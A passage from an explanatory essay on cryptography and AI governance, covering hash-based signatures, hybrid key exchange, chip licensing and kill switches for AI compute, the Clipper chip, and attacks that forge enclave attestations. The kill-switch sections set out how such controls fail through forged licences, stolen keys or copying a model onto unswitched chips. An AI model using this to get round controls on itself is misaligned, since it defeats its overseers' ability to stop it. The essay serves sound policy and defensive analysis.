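| LMS or XMSS, tree of height 20 | Under 70 bytes | About 1,800 to 2,800 bytes | About a million |
| SLH-DSA | 32 to 64 bytes | 7,856 to 49,856 bytes | Up to 2^64 |
| ML-DSA, for comparison | 1,312 to 2,592 bytes | 2,420 to 4,627 bytes | No practical limit |

### One assumption to watch

Cryptographers call an assumption weak when it requires little to be true, and hash-based signatures need about the weakest possible. In any signature scheme, computing the public key from the private key must be easy, and reversing that step must be hard. If no functions had this property, no signature scheme could be secure. ML-DSA already relies on a hash function, so switching from it to SLH-DSA removes the lattice assumption without adding another.

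Reviewers can then concentrate on one hash function and measure their progress against it. SHA-256 repeats its basic step 64 times. In 2012 Dmitry Khovratovich and colleagues found a way to reverse 45 of those steps, though it was only slightly faster than trying inputs one at a time. If that number rose quickly, or the attack came to need much less computation, people would have some warning and could move the same signature scheme to another hash function. SLH-DSA already has versions for two unrelated families of hash functions. A lattice scheme gives attackers more kinds of structure to exploit, and better attacks on one kind are little evidence of how well the others will hold up.

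Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a similar argument on 8 October 2026. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI Could Weaken Crypto Security in 2 Years* reports that he saw a "good chance" of serious damage to the practical security of lattices within two years. He compared this to the history of factoring, where better methods forced RSA users to adopt much longer keys, and asked whether AI systems might do the same to lattices much faster. Seven weeks later, in a statement quoted in AFP's *Anthropic reports cryptography advances amid fears of data risk*, Anthropic said that its own results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". That fits Buterin's forecast, although the practical damage he warned of has not happened.

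Ethereum is moving to hash-based keys and signatures, with an internal deadline of 2029, according to The Block's *Ethereum Foundation doubles protocol security team, calls AI a 'more urgent risk'* (2026). But the label "hash-based" can be misleading. Ethereum's developers have considered Poseidon, a young hash function whose simple algebraic structure reduces the computation needed for some proofs. Since 2024, the foundation has paid researchers to attack it. Cryptographers hoped to avoid algebraic structure by leaving lattices, so people can infer little about Poseidon's security from SHA-256's record.

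### Contact between strangers

Hash functions can't replace public-key encryption. Ralph Merkle came closest in the 1970s with a method in which a shop publishes a million puzzles, each hiding a different key and taking a million operations to solve. A customer solves one at random and announces the serial number found inside, so the shop knows which key to use. An eavesdropper can't tell which puzzle has that number and has to solve half of them on average. But that takes only 5 × 10^11 operations, or half a second on the machine in earlier examples, which does a trillion operations per second. To raise the eavesdropper's work to about 2^80 operations, the shop would need about 2^40 puzzles. At 32 bytes each, that means sending 35 terabytes to start one conversation.

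In 1989 Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich proved that no method can do fundamentally better than Merkle's if it uses a hash function without relying on its inner workings. Twenty years later Boaz Barak and Mohammad Mahmoody showed that Merkle's gap is about the best possible for such methods. Buterin's claim that public-key encryption cannot be built from hashes alone is slightly too strong, because a method might exploit the inner workings of one particular hash function, though nobody has found one that does.

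In Impagliazzo's Minicrypt, people could still sign software and encrypt their disks, but they couldn't communicate privately with a stranger. According to AI Frontiers, two people who wanted to use Signal might first have to meet so that one could scan a code from the other's phone, and they would lose some protection against key theft. Signal now recovers from a stolen key by agreeing on a new secret over a public channel, but in Minicrypt the two people would have to meet again.

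Nobody can visit every website's office to exchange keys, so browsers would need a distributor that shares a key with each user and each site. Users might receive theirs on something like a SIM card, which already holds a secret shared with the phone company. The distributor would send a fresh key to both ends of each connection, so it could read everything they sent each other, and a government could order it to. Officials would then have the kind of access they had wanted from the Clipper chip, which ran the Skipjack cipher. The distributor would also be a convenient place to check people's identity or age, or to cut them off from the internet. Hash-based signatures would let sites prove who wrote a page, but they wouldn't stop the distributor from reading it.

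AI Frontiers proposes dividing key distribution among, say, five distributors in different countries, so that at least three must cooperate to construct a key. Using Shamir's method, the browser could pick a random key, hide it in a curve that takes three points to determine, and send one point to the site through each distributor. Two dishonest distributors would learn nothing about the key, and two could be offline without stopping the connection. If one altered its point, the site could identify the false point because the other four would still lie on a single curve. Three distributors working together could read the traffic, so the protection depends on their independence. Governments that already share intelligence might not be independent enough.

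AI Frontiers recommends building this system early, since a hurried version would probably protect privacy less. But a distributor network would give governments a point of control that they might want to use even if public-key encryption survived. One way to limit the danger is to mix the distributors' key with a key from ML-KEM, a lattice scheme. An eavesdropper would then have to break ML-KEM and also corrupt three distributors. WireGuard, a popular program for private networks, already lets two computers combine a secret delivered in advance with their public-key agreement. According to NPR, the Cryptography Incident Review Group advised combining schemes with "different mathematical foundations". Mixing the two keys fits that advice well, because the distributors' key doesn't depend on any hard mathematical problem.

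### Simple mathematics on complicated machines

A person can check all of Shannon's half-page proof, but the proof doesn't cover the phone that applies the pad. The phone runs millions of lines of code on a chip with billions of transistors, and any of them might copy the key. Attackers often prefer to steal secrets rather than break the encryption. Websites give logged-in users a digital pass called a token, and one reader commenting on Schneier's *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* (2026) wrote that AI doesn't need to break tokens because "it just needs to know how to steal them".

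Signature chips can also leak their keys by accident. In 2018 Laurent Castelnovi, Ange Martinelli and Thomas Prest showed that a single computing error at the wrong moment can make the scheme behind SLH-DSA sign two different values with the same one-time key, which lets an attacker forge signatures. The security proof is still correct, but it assumes that the machine calculates correctly.

Simple mathematics reduces how much of a device people have to trust, though it doesn't make the device trustworthy. Checking a hash-based signature requires little beyond repeated hashing, so the program can be short. *SPHINCS minus*, for example, describes programs that check such signatures on Ethereum and come with a machine-checked proof in Lean. Somebody still has to read the statement of that proof, and the chip that runs the program still has to work.

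People can authenticate very short messages without a computer. With a ten-digit prime, twenty rolls of a ten-sided die produce both secret numbers for a one-time tag. The sender looks up the message in a printed list of numbered orders, multiplies two ten-digit numbers, adds a third and divides by the prime, which takes perhaps a quarter of an hour with a pencil. A forger has about one chance in ten billion per attempt. The method is far too slow for a web page but fast enough for some rare and important orders, such as a command to stop a machine. The machine that receives the order must still check the tag and obey.

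## Kill switches for algorithms, chips and AI systems

A stop command authenticated with dice and a pencil is about the simplest kill switch possible. People also use the term for three larger measures: withdrawing an algorithm from use, disabling the chips that AI systems run on, and cutting a single AI system's power or network connection. None of these can show whether a cipher is secure. At most, they let people act on a check they have already made or give them time to finish one.

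### Withdrawing an algorithm

HAWK's designers withdrew it soon after Mythos's attack, and no bank or browser had to change anything because the scheme was only a candidate. Removing an algorithm from systems that already depend on it is much slower. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues showed how to find two files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint about 2,000 times faster than should be possible for a hash function of that length. Browsers accepted website certificates based on SHA-1 until 2017, and NIST has given American agencies until the end of 2030 to stop using it. That deadline is 25 years after the 2005 result, longer than the 10 to 20 years NIST estimates for a replacement.

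*Crypto-agility* is the ability of deployed systems to quickly replace one scheme with another. The independent cryptographers who assessed Anthropic's lattice results recommended it in their November statement, which NPR quotes. An agile organisation knows where it uses each scheme, and its software already contains an alternative. But it still can't remove the old scheme until the last important customer or supplier has the new one.

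During that wait, attackers may be able to force people back to the weaker scheme. When a browser connects to a site, it sends a list of the schemes it supports, and the site picks one. American export rules in the 1990s limited foreign software to weak keys, and many sites still supported an "export-grade" option long after the rules had gone. In 2015 David Adrian, Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues described Logjam, an attack on this option. An attacker who controls part of the network rewrites the browser's list to offer only the export-grade option. The site replies with 512-bit numbers, and the attacker relabels the reply as an ordinary exchange. The browser still accepts the site's signature, because it covers the numbers but not the name of the option. After a week of preparatory calculation for one widely used prime, the group could break a connection in about a minute. Roughly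 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

The current version of web encryption prevents this by signing the whole negotiation, and it has dropped the old options. WireGuard, the private-network program, gives users no choice of scheme, so an attacker has nothing to downgrade. But if one of WireGuard's schemes failed, every user would need a new version of the program.

The new version would arrive as a signed update, so withdrawing an algorithm safely requires at least one signature scheme that still works. In 2012 investigators found that spyware called Flame had spread by posing as a Windows update. Its makers had forged a Microsoft certificate by exploiting MD5, a hash function that cryptographers had broken eight years earlier but one Microsoft service still used. Microsoft could send out a repair because its other signatures were still secure.

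People can withdraw a scheme once an attack has recovered its keys, even if nobody understands why the scheme failed. A standards body can also withdraw a scheme because no specialist will still vouch for it. But withdrawal doesn't begin until somebody reports the weakness, which is too late to protect messages an adversary has already recorded.

### Two schemes at once

A hybrid key exchange makes the sudden withdrawal of an algorithm less urgent. The browser and the site run ML-KEM and an elliptic-curve exchange side by side, then hash the two secrets into one key. An attacker who recovers only one secret can't calculate the key. Adding the elliptic-curve exchange to ML-KEM-768 increases the data the two sides send to agree on a key by less than 3%.

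In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet, was deciding whether to publish a document on using ML-KEM alone for web connections. One supporter argued that no known attack benefits from the extra structure in ML-KEM's lattices at the sizes in use. They added that ML-KEM's underlying problem has a reduction from its hardest instances to random ones, which RSA and elliptic curves never had.

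Daniel Bernstein answered both points on the cr.yp.to blog, in *Understanding lattice risks* (2026). A paper from February 2026 claims to save a few bits by exploiting that structure. General attacks on lattices keep improving. A 2010 paper proposed lattices of dimension 256 and estimated that breaking them would take about 2^150 operations, but later attacks forced designers to use much larger dimensions. The best complete proof of the reduction that Bernstein knows of requires dimensions above 10,000, and ML-KEM's largest is 1,024.

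He also showed that elliptic curves do have such a reduction. Suppose someone has a method that recovers *s* from *sG* for random points on a curve, where *G* is a fixed public point. To solve one particular hard case, she picks a random number *r* and calculates

*sG* + *rG* = (*s* + *r*)*G*.

The result is a random point, so her method gives her *s* + *r*, and she subtracts *r* to get *s*. This correctly answers the supporter, but it shows only that no point on the curve is much harder than the average one.

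Bernstein's most practical argument for hybrids is that they limit the damage from flawed code. The original software for ML-KEM went through three rounds of emergency patches because its running time leaked information about keys, and most other ML-KEM libraries needed patches too. With a hybrid, an attacker who learned the ML-KEM key this way would still have to break the elliptic-curve exchange. A hybrid wouldn't help with every bug, since an error that let an attacker take over the whole program would expose both secrets.

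Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argues against relying on hybrids for long. They add complexity, and once quantum computers can break elliptic curves, the elliptic-curve half will give no protection and organisations will have to migrate again to remove it. That is a good reason to plan for its removal, but it is still worth including now because the overhead is small and AI systems are finding both programming errors and new attacks.

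A hybrid with elliptic curves would not help against every attack on lattices. Anthropic's algorithm from November needs a quantum computer, and any machine able to run it could also break elliptic curves. To protect against an improved version, people would have to combine ML-KEM with another post-quantum scheme or with a secret the two sides shared in advance.

### Chips that need permission to run

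In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, described *offline licensing*, a way to make AI chips useless to smugglers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares a licence to a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computation. Kulp's team also proposed limiting which other chips a chip can connect to, so that buyers could not combine small shipments into a supercomputer.

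In its most secure form, licensing works like this:

1. The chip generates a fresh random number, and its owner sends the number to a licensing authority.
2. If the authority wants the chip to keep running, it signs the number and returns the signature. This is the licence.
3. The chip checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer built in, and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
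4. Every operation reduces the allowance. When it reaches zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

The fresh number prevents owners from reusing an old licence. The chip stops by default because nobody can reliably send a stop signal to a smuggled chip with no internet connection.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a simpler version that manufacturers could add to existing chips by changing their firmware, the software built into the hardware. Petrie's sample licence allows one chip 10^15 clock cycles, or about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. Owners could stockpile licences, so he suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its earlier ones. The length of a licence also determines how fast the switch works, because some chips with week-long licences would run for another week after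 the authority stopped issuing them.

Physical attacks are the main weakness of the firmware version. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes scattering thousands of small *security blocks* through each chip. Each block controls a minor but essential function, such as sending data left or right, and needs its own licence. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

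*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader system, which a British government research agency commissioned. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sets out ways to build it, using a separate "guarantee processor" in a secure enclosure. This processor could enforce rules about what a chip computes, whereas a licence only controls whether the chip runs.

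*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls licensing a "controllable pause button" for AI development. An authority can require an inspection before each renewal and stop licensing any chips that inspectors find missing, though licensing doesn't check anything by itself. People would still have to trust that the chips stop working without a licence, and most could know this only from others' testimony.

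### A law without an off switch

American legislators have settled for much less. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* describes an earlier version that would have made officials assess whether chips also needed a kill switch. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a softer bill 42–0, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, drafted for the annual defence bill, states that nothing in it directs the government to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

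Under that wording, exporters would have a year to adopt a way to verify that chips had not been diverted, such as inspections, signed assurances from the owner or location checks. Chips inside the United States would be exempt. On 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to include the bill in the final defence package, according to unnamed people quoted in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not yet passed the package. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections would give smugglers time to move things before the inspectors arrived.

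The location check relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip returns a reply that proves its identity. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. This check also depends on signatures, because a smuggler who could forge the chip's reply could use an ordinary computer in Malaysia to answer for a chip in China.

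The claim that chips can't be tracked now looks weak. In March the American semiconductor industry's association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its own monitoring software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

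Nvidia's objection to kill switches is more serious. The company published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* in August 2025, after Chinese regulators had summoned it to explain whether its chips contained backdoors, as PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia* reports. Nvidia argues that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its chips run medical scanners and air-traffic radar, and it says a switch would add a single point of failure that users couldn't remove. It compares this to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

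Part of this argument applies only to secret switches, because anyone can examine a published licensing design, and an attacker learns nothing useful from the public key inside the chip. The point about a single failure also applies to public designs, since one signing key might control a million chips. Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government announced Clipper, a chip that encrypted telephone calls with a secret cipher called Skipjack. Each chip contained its own 80-bit key, and the government kept a copy in two parts. One agency held a random number, and another held the key combined with that number by ⊕. As with a one-time pad, neither part revealed anything about the key without the other. Officials with a court order could collect both parts, rebuild the key and listen to the calls.

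To do that, they needed to know which chip had made a call and which temporary key it had used. Before each call, every chip therefore sent a 128-bit access field containing its 32-bit serial number, the temporary key encrypted under the chip's own key, and a 16-bit checksum. The receiving chip decrypted only if the checksum was correct, so in theory nobody could use Skipjack without giving the government access.

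In 1994 Matt Blaze tested this on a prototype card that used the same system. He didn't know how Skipjack worked and couldn't open the chip, but he could feed it access fields and see which ones it accepted. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a random field passes about once in that many attempts. His card took about 38 milliseconds per attempt and found an acceptable field in 42 minutes on average. The sender could attach that field to a message, and the recipient's chip would decrypt it normally. Officials who intercepted the message would find only a meaningless serial number and key.

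Forty-two minutes was too long for someone waiting to make a telephone call, but acceptable for a stored file or an email. With a 128-bit checksum the same search would have taken about 10^29 years, but the entire field, including the checksum, was only 128 bits long. The following year Yair Frankel and Moti Yung found further weaknesses. Few people bought Clipper devices, and by 1996 the government had abandoned the chip. After the government declassified Skipjack in 1998, Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir soon found an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds, though the attack was only slightly faster than trying every key.

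Blaze, an outsider, didn't need to understand the secret cipher because he attacked the mechanism around it. Dividing the key between two agencies didn't prevent this, because his method didn't involve the key.

Clipper supports Nvidia's case less directly than the company suggests. The flaw Blaze found let users escape the government's control, but it didn't let criminals listen to anyone's calls. The corresponding failure in a licensed chip would be a forged licence, which would free the chip without harming its owner. A licensing key also can't be used to read anyone's data unless someone has added a backdoor. Clipper's history does show that governments should let outsiders attack such a mechanism before requiring anyone to use it.

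### When the switch depends on a signature

People want remote switches partly in case an AI system becomes dangerous, and one dangerous ability would be breaking signature schemes, which the switches themselves rely on. The effect of a break depends on whether the chip stops or runs by default.

| What happens | Chip that stops unless licensed | Chip that runs until ordered to stop |
|---|---|---|
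| Someone breaks the signature scheme | They can forge licences, so the authority can no longer stop the chips | They can forge stop orders and shut down every chip they can reach |
| Someone steals the only signing key | The same, for all chips that accept that key | The same, for all chips that accept that key |
| The authority loses every copy of the key | All chips stop for good when their licences run out | Nobody can order the chips to stop |
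| The owner disconnects the chip | It stops when its allowance runs out | It keeps running |
| Someone breaks elliptic curves, but the chip uses hash-based signatures | No change | No change |
| Someone steals two of five keys, and an order needs three signatures | No change | No change |
| Someone breaks the scheme that all five key holders use | They can forge every signature, so the authority loses control | They can forge every signature and stop the chips |

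If the cryptographic scheme is broken, licensed chips keep running, while strangers can shut down the chips that obey stop orders. The first failure is worse for someone worried about a dangerous AI system, because the means of stopping the system is lost, but a hospital would prefer it to having a stranger shut down its chips.

Petrie's main design uses an elliptic-curve signature scheme and permanently fixes the public key in the circuit. This protects the chip from tampering, but the scheme can't be replaced, and a quantum computer would break it. He recommends mixing blocks that use different algorithms, which would work like a hybrid because a chip with forged licences for only some blocks still couldn't compute correctly.

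Hash-based signatures suit this job well. Suppose a million chips have 1,000 blocks each, and every block needs two licences a day. The authority could collect a random number from each of the billion blocks, hash the numbers together in a tree, and sign only the hash at the top. Each block would receive that signature and the 30 neighbouring hashes (960 bytes) that connect its number to the top. Even if the authority signed a new batch every five minutes, it would make about 526,000 signatures in five years, fewer than the million that a hash-based key with a tree of height 20 can make.

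Petrie also sketches a block that uses no cryptography. The manufacturer stores 10,000 secret random bits in the block and gives the authority a copy. For each licence, the block picks 50 positions at random, and the authority must supply the bits stored there. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the secret. To forge the next licence, she would have to guess about 25 bits, which takes roughly a year at one attempt a second. Mathematical knowledge would not help her. But if every block on a million chips worked this way, the authority would have to store about 1.25 terabytes of secrets, and anyone who stole them could license all the chips.

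### Who holds the key

Having several key holders protects against theft and accidents. Suppose each key has a 5% chance of being stolen while the chips are in use. With one key, the risk is 5%. If a licence needs signatures from three of five holders, a thief has to steal at least three keys, and the risk falls to about 0.12%. If each key also has a 5% chance of being lost, the chance that too few remain to sign a licence is also about 0.12%. Requiring all five signatures would make theft almost impossible, but there would be a 23% chance of losing at least one key, and with it the use of every chip. These figures assume that thefts and accidents are independent, but if all five holders kept their keys in the same model of safe, they might lose them all to the same flaw.

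As the table's last row shows, dividing the authority doesn't protect against a broken signature scheme if all the holders use the same one, because someone who breaks it can sign for everyone. A switch therefore needs a conservative signature scheme as well as divided authority.

A government that could refuse licences might also misuse the key, for example by shutting down a foreign rival's hospitals or punishing a company that criticised it. With a three-of-five rule, three holders would have to refuse before the chips stopped, so placing the holders in countries with different interests and publishing every refusal would help. Three holders who agreed with one another could still abuse their power. In that case, Nvidia's comparison with the car dealer is fair, because the chips' owner would have no way to restart them.

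The key would also attract attackers who only wanted to cause damage. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places to protect against deliberate destruction, using separate keys for different batches of chips, and issuing licences that last for days so that people have time to repair a failed connection. In an emergency, couriers could carry licences on storage devices. But more backups give thieves more places to look, and longer licences make the switch slower to take effect.

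### Cutting the power

Someone who opens a circuit breaker by hand doesn't need a cryptographic signature. Data centres have batteries and generators that take over when the public supply fails, so staff have to disconnect the machines directly. They can then check that the power meter reads zero, which any citizen can do, just as any citizen can count paper ballots. The breaker loses this advantage if staff operate it over a network, because it then depends on passwords or signatures.

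Cutting a system's network connection stops it from reaching anyone outside but leaves the contents of its memory for investigators to examine, while turning off the power erases most of that memory. Disconnecting one cable may not be enough if nobody knows how the system has been communicating.

Neither method stops copies of a model elsewhere. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second could transfer it in about 13 minutes. Thirteen H100 chips have enough memory to hold it. Petrie's off-switch is meant to prevent people from unlocking 10,000 or more chips, so it might stop them from training a successor or running the copy for millions of users. It is not designed to keep a determined group from running one copy. Older chips would have no such switch, and some manufacturers might refuse to include one.

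People cannot recall an attack once somebody has published it. If an AI system found a fast way to break ML-KEM, the attack program might be a few pages long. Turning off the AI system would not make any key safe again, and people would still have to withdraw ML-KEM.

A shutdown can give reviewers time. The attack on 7-round AES took about eight weeks of one person's work to check. If 40 such claims were waiting and the laboratory turned its model off for three months, 25 reviewers could just about check them all in that time. They would learn which attacks worked, but they couldn't ask the model how it had found them. Unless the laboratory had saved the model's working notes, the reviewers would have to reconstruct the ideas themselves.

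## Hardware that people can inspect

If a laboratory promises to keep a model switched off, outsiders have to trust the laboratory or rely on a report from its chips. Most other checks depend on chips too. Lean's kernel runs on a processor, and so does the program that recovers a HAWK-256 key. A person can read the kernel, but the processor that runs it may have billions of transistors.

### What a chip can report about itself

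A *root of trust* is the part of a device that all its security checks rely on and that nothing else in the device checks. In a server processor, it is usually a secret number that the manufacturer stored in the chip, along with a small separate processor that can use it. A *secure enclave* is an area where a program runs in encrypted memory, so even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read the program's data. Cloud companies rent out enclaves big enough for a whole virtual machine, using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. *Attestation* is a signed statement by the chip about which software it is running.

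Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain how AMD's version works. Suppose a hospital wants to process patient records on a cloud company's server:

1. In the factory, AMD stores a secret in the chip's fuses. The chip derives a signing key from it, and AMD issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the hospital's program starts, the chip's security processor takes its fingerprint, one page of memory at a time.
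3. The hospital sends a fresh random number, and the program passes it to the security processor.
4. The security processor signs a report that contains the fingerprint and the number.
5. The hospital checks the signature, AMD's certificate and the number. It then compares the fingerprint with one calculated from its own copy of the program.

In step 2, each page *i* changes the running fingerprint *d*:

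*d*ᵢ = SHA-384(*d*ᵢ₋₁, hash of page *i*, its address, its type and its permissions)

Each value depends on the one before it, so changing one byte or loading two pages in the wrong order produces a different final value.

The hospital now knows that a chip with an AMD certificate reported starting this program, but not whether the program is sound, because the chip will attest to a backdoored program just as accurately. The fingerprint also leaves out anything the program loads later, and the hospital has to trust AMD's factory, keys and firmware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that nothing in the design would stop a manufacturer and a spy agency from producing valid attestations for a fake enclave.

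The hospital also has to trust the cloud company not to physically tamper with the running machine. Asad and colleagues explain that the design assumes this, even though it also assumes that the company's software may be hostile.

### Enclaves opened for under $1,000

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that break this second assumption. Each uses an *interposer*, a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory. The Battering RAM device cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, one of the universities behind the attack. WireTap needed less than $1,000 of second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar cost for the third attack, which works on newer servers. An earlier estimate put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

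The attacks all exploit the fact that these processors encrypt memory deterministically. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. Intel's enclaves for personal computers had stronger protection but could cover only 512 megabytes. The server versions gave up some of that protection to cover up to a terabyte.

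The TEE.fail attack extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. An attacker with those keys could sign a report for any program, including one running without protection, and the report would pass as genuine. A hospital that relied on Intel's attestation would accept the report and send its records to an unprotected machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, gives attack times of under 45 minutes for WireTap and about 15 minutes for TEE.fail.

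Intel replied to the first two attacks that its memory encryption was never meant to withstand someone with physical access, and cited a 2021 paper of its own. It did not plan to list the attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said that AMD planned no mitigations. Although the makers had stated this limit in advance, many customers used enclaves so that they wouldn't have to trust the operator, and some blockchain networks accepted any machine with a valid attestation, wherever it was. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said that it can't fix the encryption of existing processors with an update.

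In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described a $159 interposer that silently discards some of the processor's writes to memory, so the processor later reads old data as if it were current. On Intel's TDX, the researchers used this to give their own virtual machine the fingerprint of a legitimate program, and the chip signed a valid report for it. The forgery works even in the stronger memory-protection mode that Intel recommended in 2025 against Battering RAM. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that Intel and AMD again called the attack outside their threat models.

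That answer does not apply to attacks that need only software. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how a cloud company's software could read and change a virtual machine's protected memory on AMD servers, or forge valid attestation reports. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) also covers *SKYFALL*, which leaks data from the same kind of virtual machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how software alone can extract the secret from which an older generation of AMD chips derives its attestation keys.

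### Who has the machine?

An ordinary attestation doesn't show where a chip is. The Ritual employee points out that Google publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines, so anyone can run it on an Intel server in a basement. The attestation would look exactly like one from a Google data centre.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that organisations sign the identification numbers of the chips they own. A customer would compare the number in the attestation with the signed one, which adds about five milliseconds. This would expose the server in the basement, but it relies on the organisation to guard its machines, so the customer is again trusting the operator. Intel has a similar scheme for its own chips.

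Even a genuine machine in the right building may not be the one that receives the data. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on how a customer can verify one server but unknowingly encrypt data to another. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

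Attestation still has some value for a hospital that uses a cloud company's machines, because the company would have to attack its own customer deliberately, and its staff might report the attack. It is much weaker evidence about an AI laboratory that owns its chips, because the laboratory is the party being inspected and has all the physical access these attacks require. Inspectors would need to visit and seal the machines as well as read the attestation reports.

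### Certified chips that failed

Smart cards and security keys are meant to resist attacks by people who hold them, and independent laboratories test them for this. The German company Infineon sold certified chips with two serious flaws. One went unnoticed for about five years and the other for 14.

In 2017 Matúš Nemec and colleagues showed that an Infineon software library, used in chips since at least 2012, made weak RSA keys. To save time, the library picked only primes that, when divided by any small prime on a long list, leave the same remainder as some power of 65,537. When the divisor is 11, those powers leave only 1 or 10. A public key is the product of two such primes, so it also leaves 1 or 10, while an ordinary key can leave any remainder from 1 to 10. When the divisor is 37, an Infineon key has 3 possible remainders and an ordinary key has 36. About 1 in 60 ordinary keys passes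 both tests, and testing with more primes makes a false match very unlikely.

The same structure helped attackers factor the keys. Nemec's group estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would cost at most $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing. Estonia had to replace the keys on about 750,000 identity cards. Anyone with a collection of public keys could have noticed the pattern without opening a chip, but people had little reason to look because of the certificates.

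In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab found that the chipmaker Infineon's elliptic-curve code leaked private keys. The time one calculation took depended on a secret number. Roche measured the chip's electromagnetic signals with about $11,000 of equipment and recovered the key from a YubiKey, a popular device for logging in to websites. An attacker would need to have the device for a few minutes and open its case. The flaw had gone unnoticed in some 80 certification evaluations. Owners couldn't update the YubiKeys they already had.

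A certificate relies on the word of a laboratory that has often promised to keep the chip's design secret. In both cases, outsiders found the flaw by studying what the chip produced or emitted.

### Looking inside a chip

A malicious change is harder to find than a mistake, because its maker wants it to pass the tests. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues designed one for a random-number generator like the one in Intel's processors. They altered the chemical treatment of a few transistors so that most of the generator's secret bits became constant. Its keys appeared to have 128 random bits but had only 32, leaving about four billion possibilities. The output still passed statistical tests and the generator's self-test. The wiring didn't change, so ordinary optical inspection would have missed the alteration. A year later, Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues showed that an electron microscope could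 reveal such changes.

Endres Puschner and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of inspection on four chips. One team made small changes to the design files. A second team compared the original files with electron-microscope images of the manufactured chips and found 37 of the 40 changes. It also had to examine about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million *cells*, the small groups of transistors that make up a circuit.

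Modern chips have so many transistors that this is very hard to scale up. The 6502, the processor in several early home computers, had about 3,500 transistors, and enthusiasts have photographed and traced all of them. At one transistor a second, a person could look at all of them in an hour, but the 80 billion in an H100 would take about 2,500 years. Software can do most of the comparison, but it also raises false alarms. If a cell averages eight transistors, the H100 has ten billion cells, and Puschner's rate of false alarms would produce about 3.3 million. Checking them at a minute each would take one person 28 working years.

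Electron microscopy destroys the chip, so buyers can examine only a sample. If somebody has altered 1% of a large batch, a buyer who examines 300 chips has a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If they have altered only one chip in a shipment of 10,000, the chance falls to 3%.

The hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang has worked on ways to check a chip that leave it usable. Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, and in 2023 he showed that a modified camera can photograph a working chip's circuits through its back if the packaging leaves the silicon exposed. The image resolves details about a thousandth of a millimetre across. On an H100, a square that wide contains about 100 transistors. An owner could therefore rule out an extra processor or a large block of hidden memory, but not a change to a few gates.

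A photograph is more useful when people know what the chip should look like. OpenTitan, which Google and its partners launched in 2019, is a published design for a root of trust. Anyone can check its circuits for mistakes before a factory makes the chip. But the factory supplies some components whose designs it keeps secret, and publishing a design doesn't show that a particular chip follows it.

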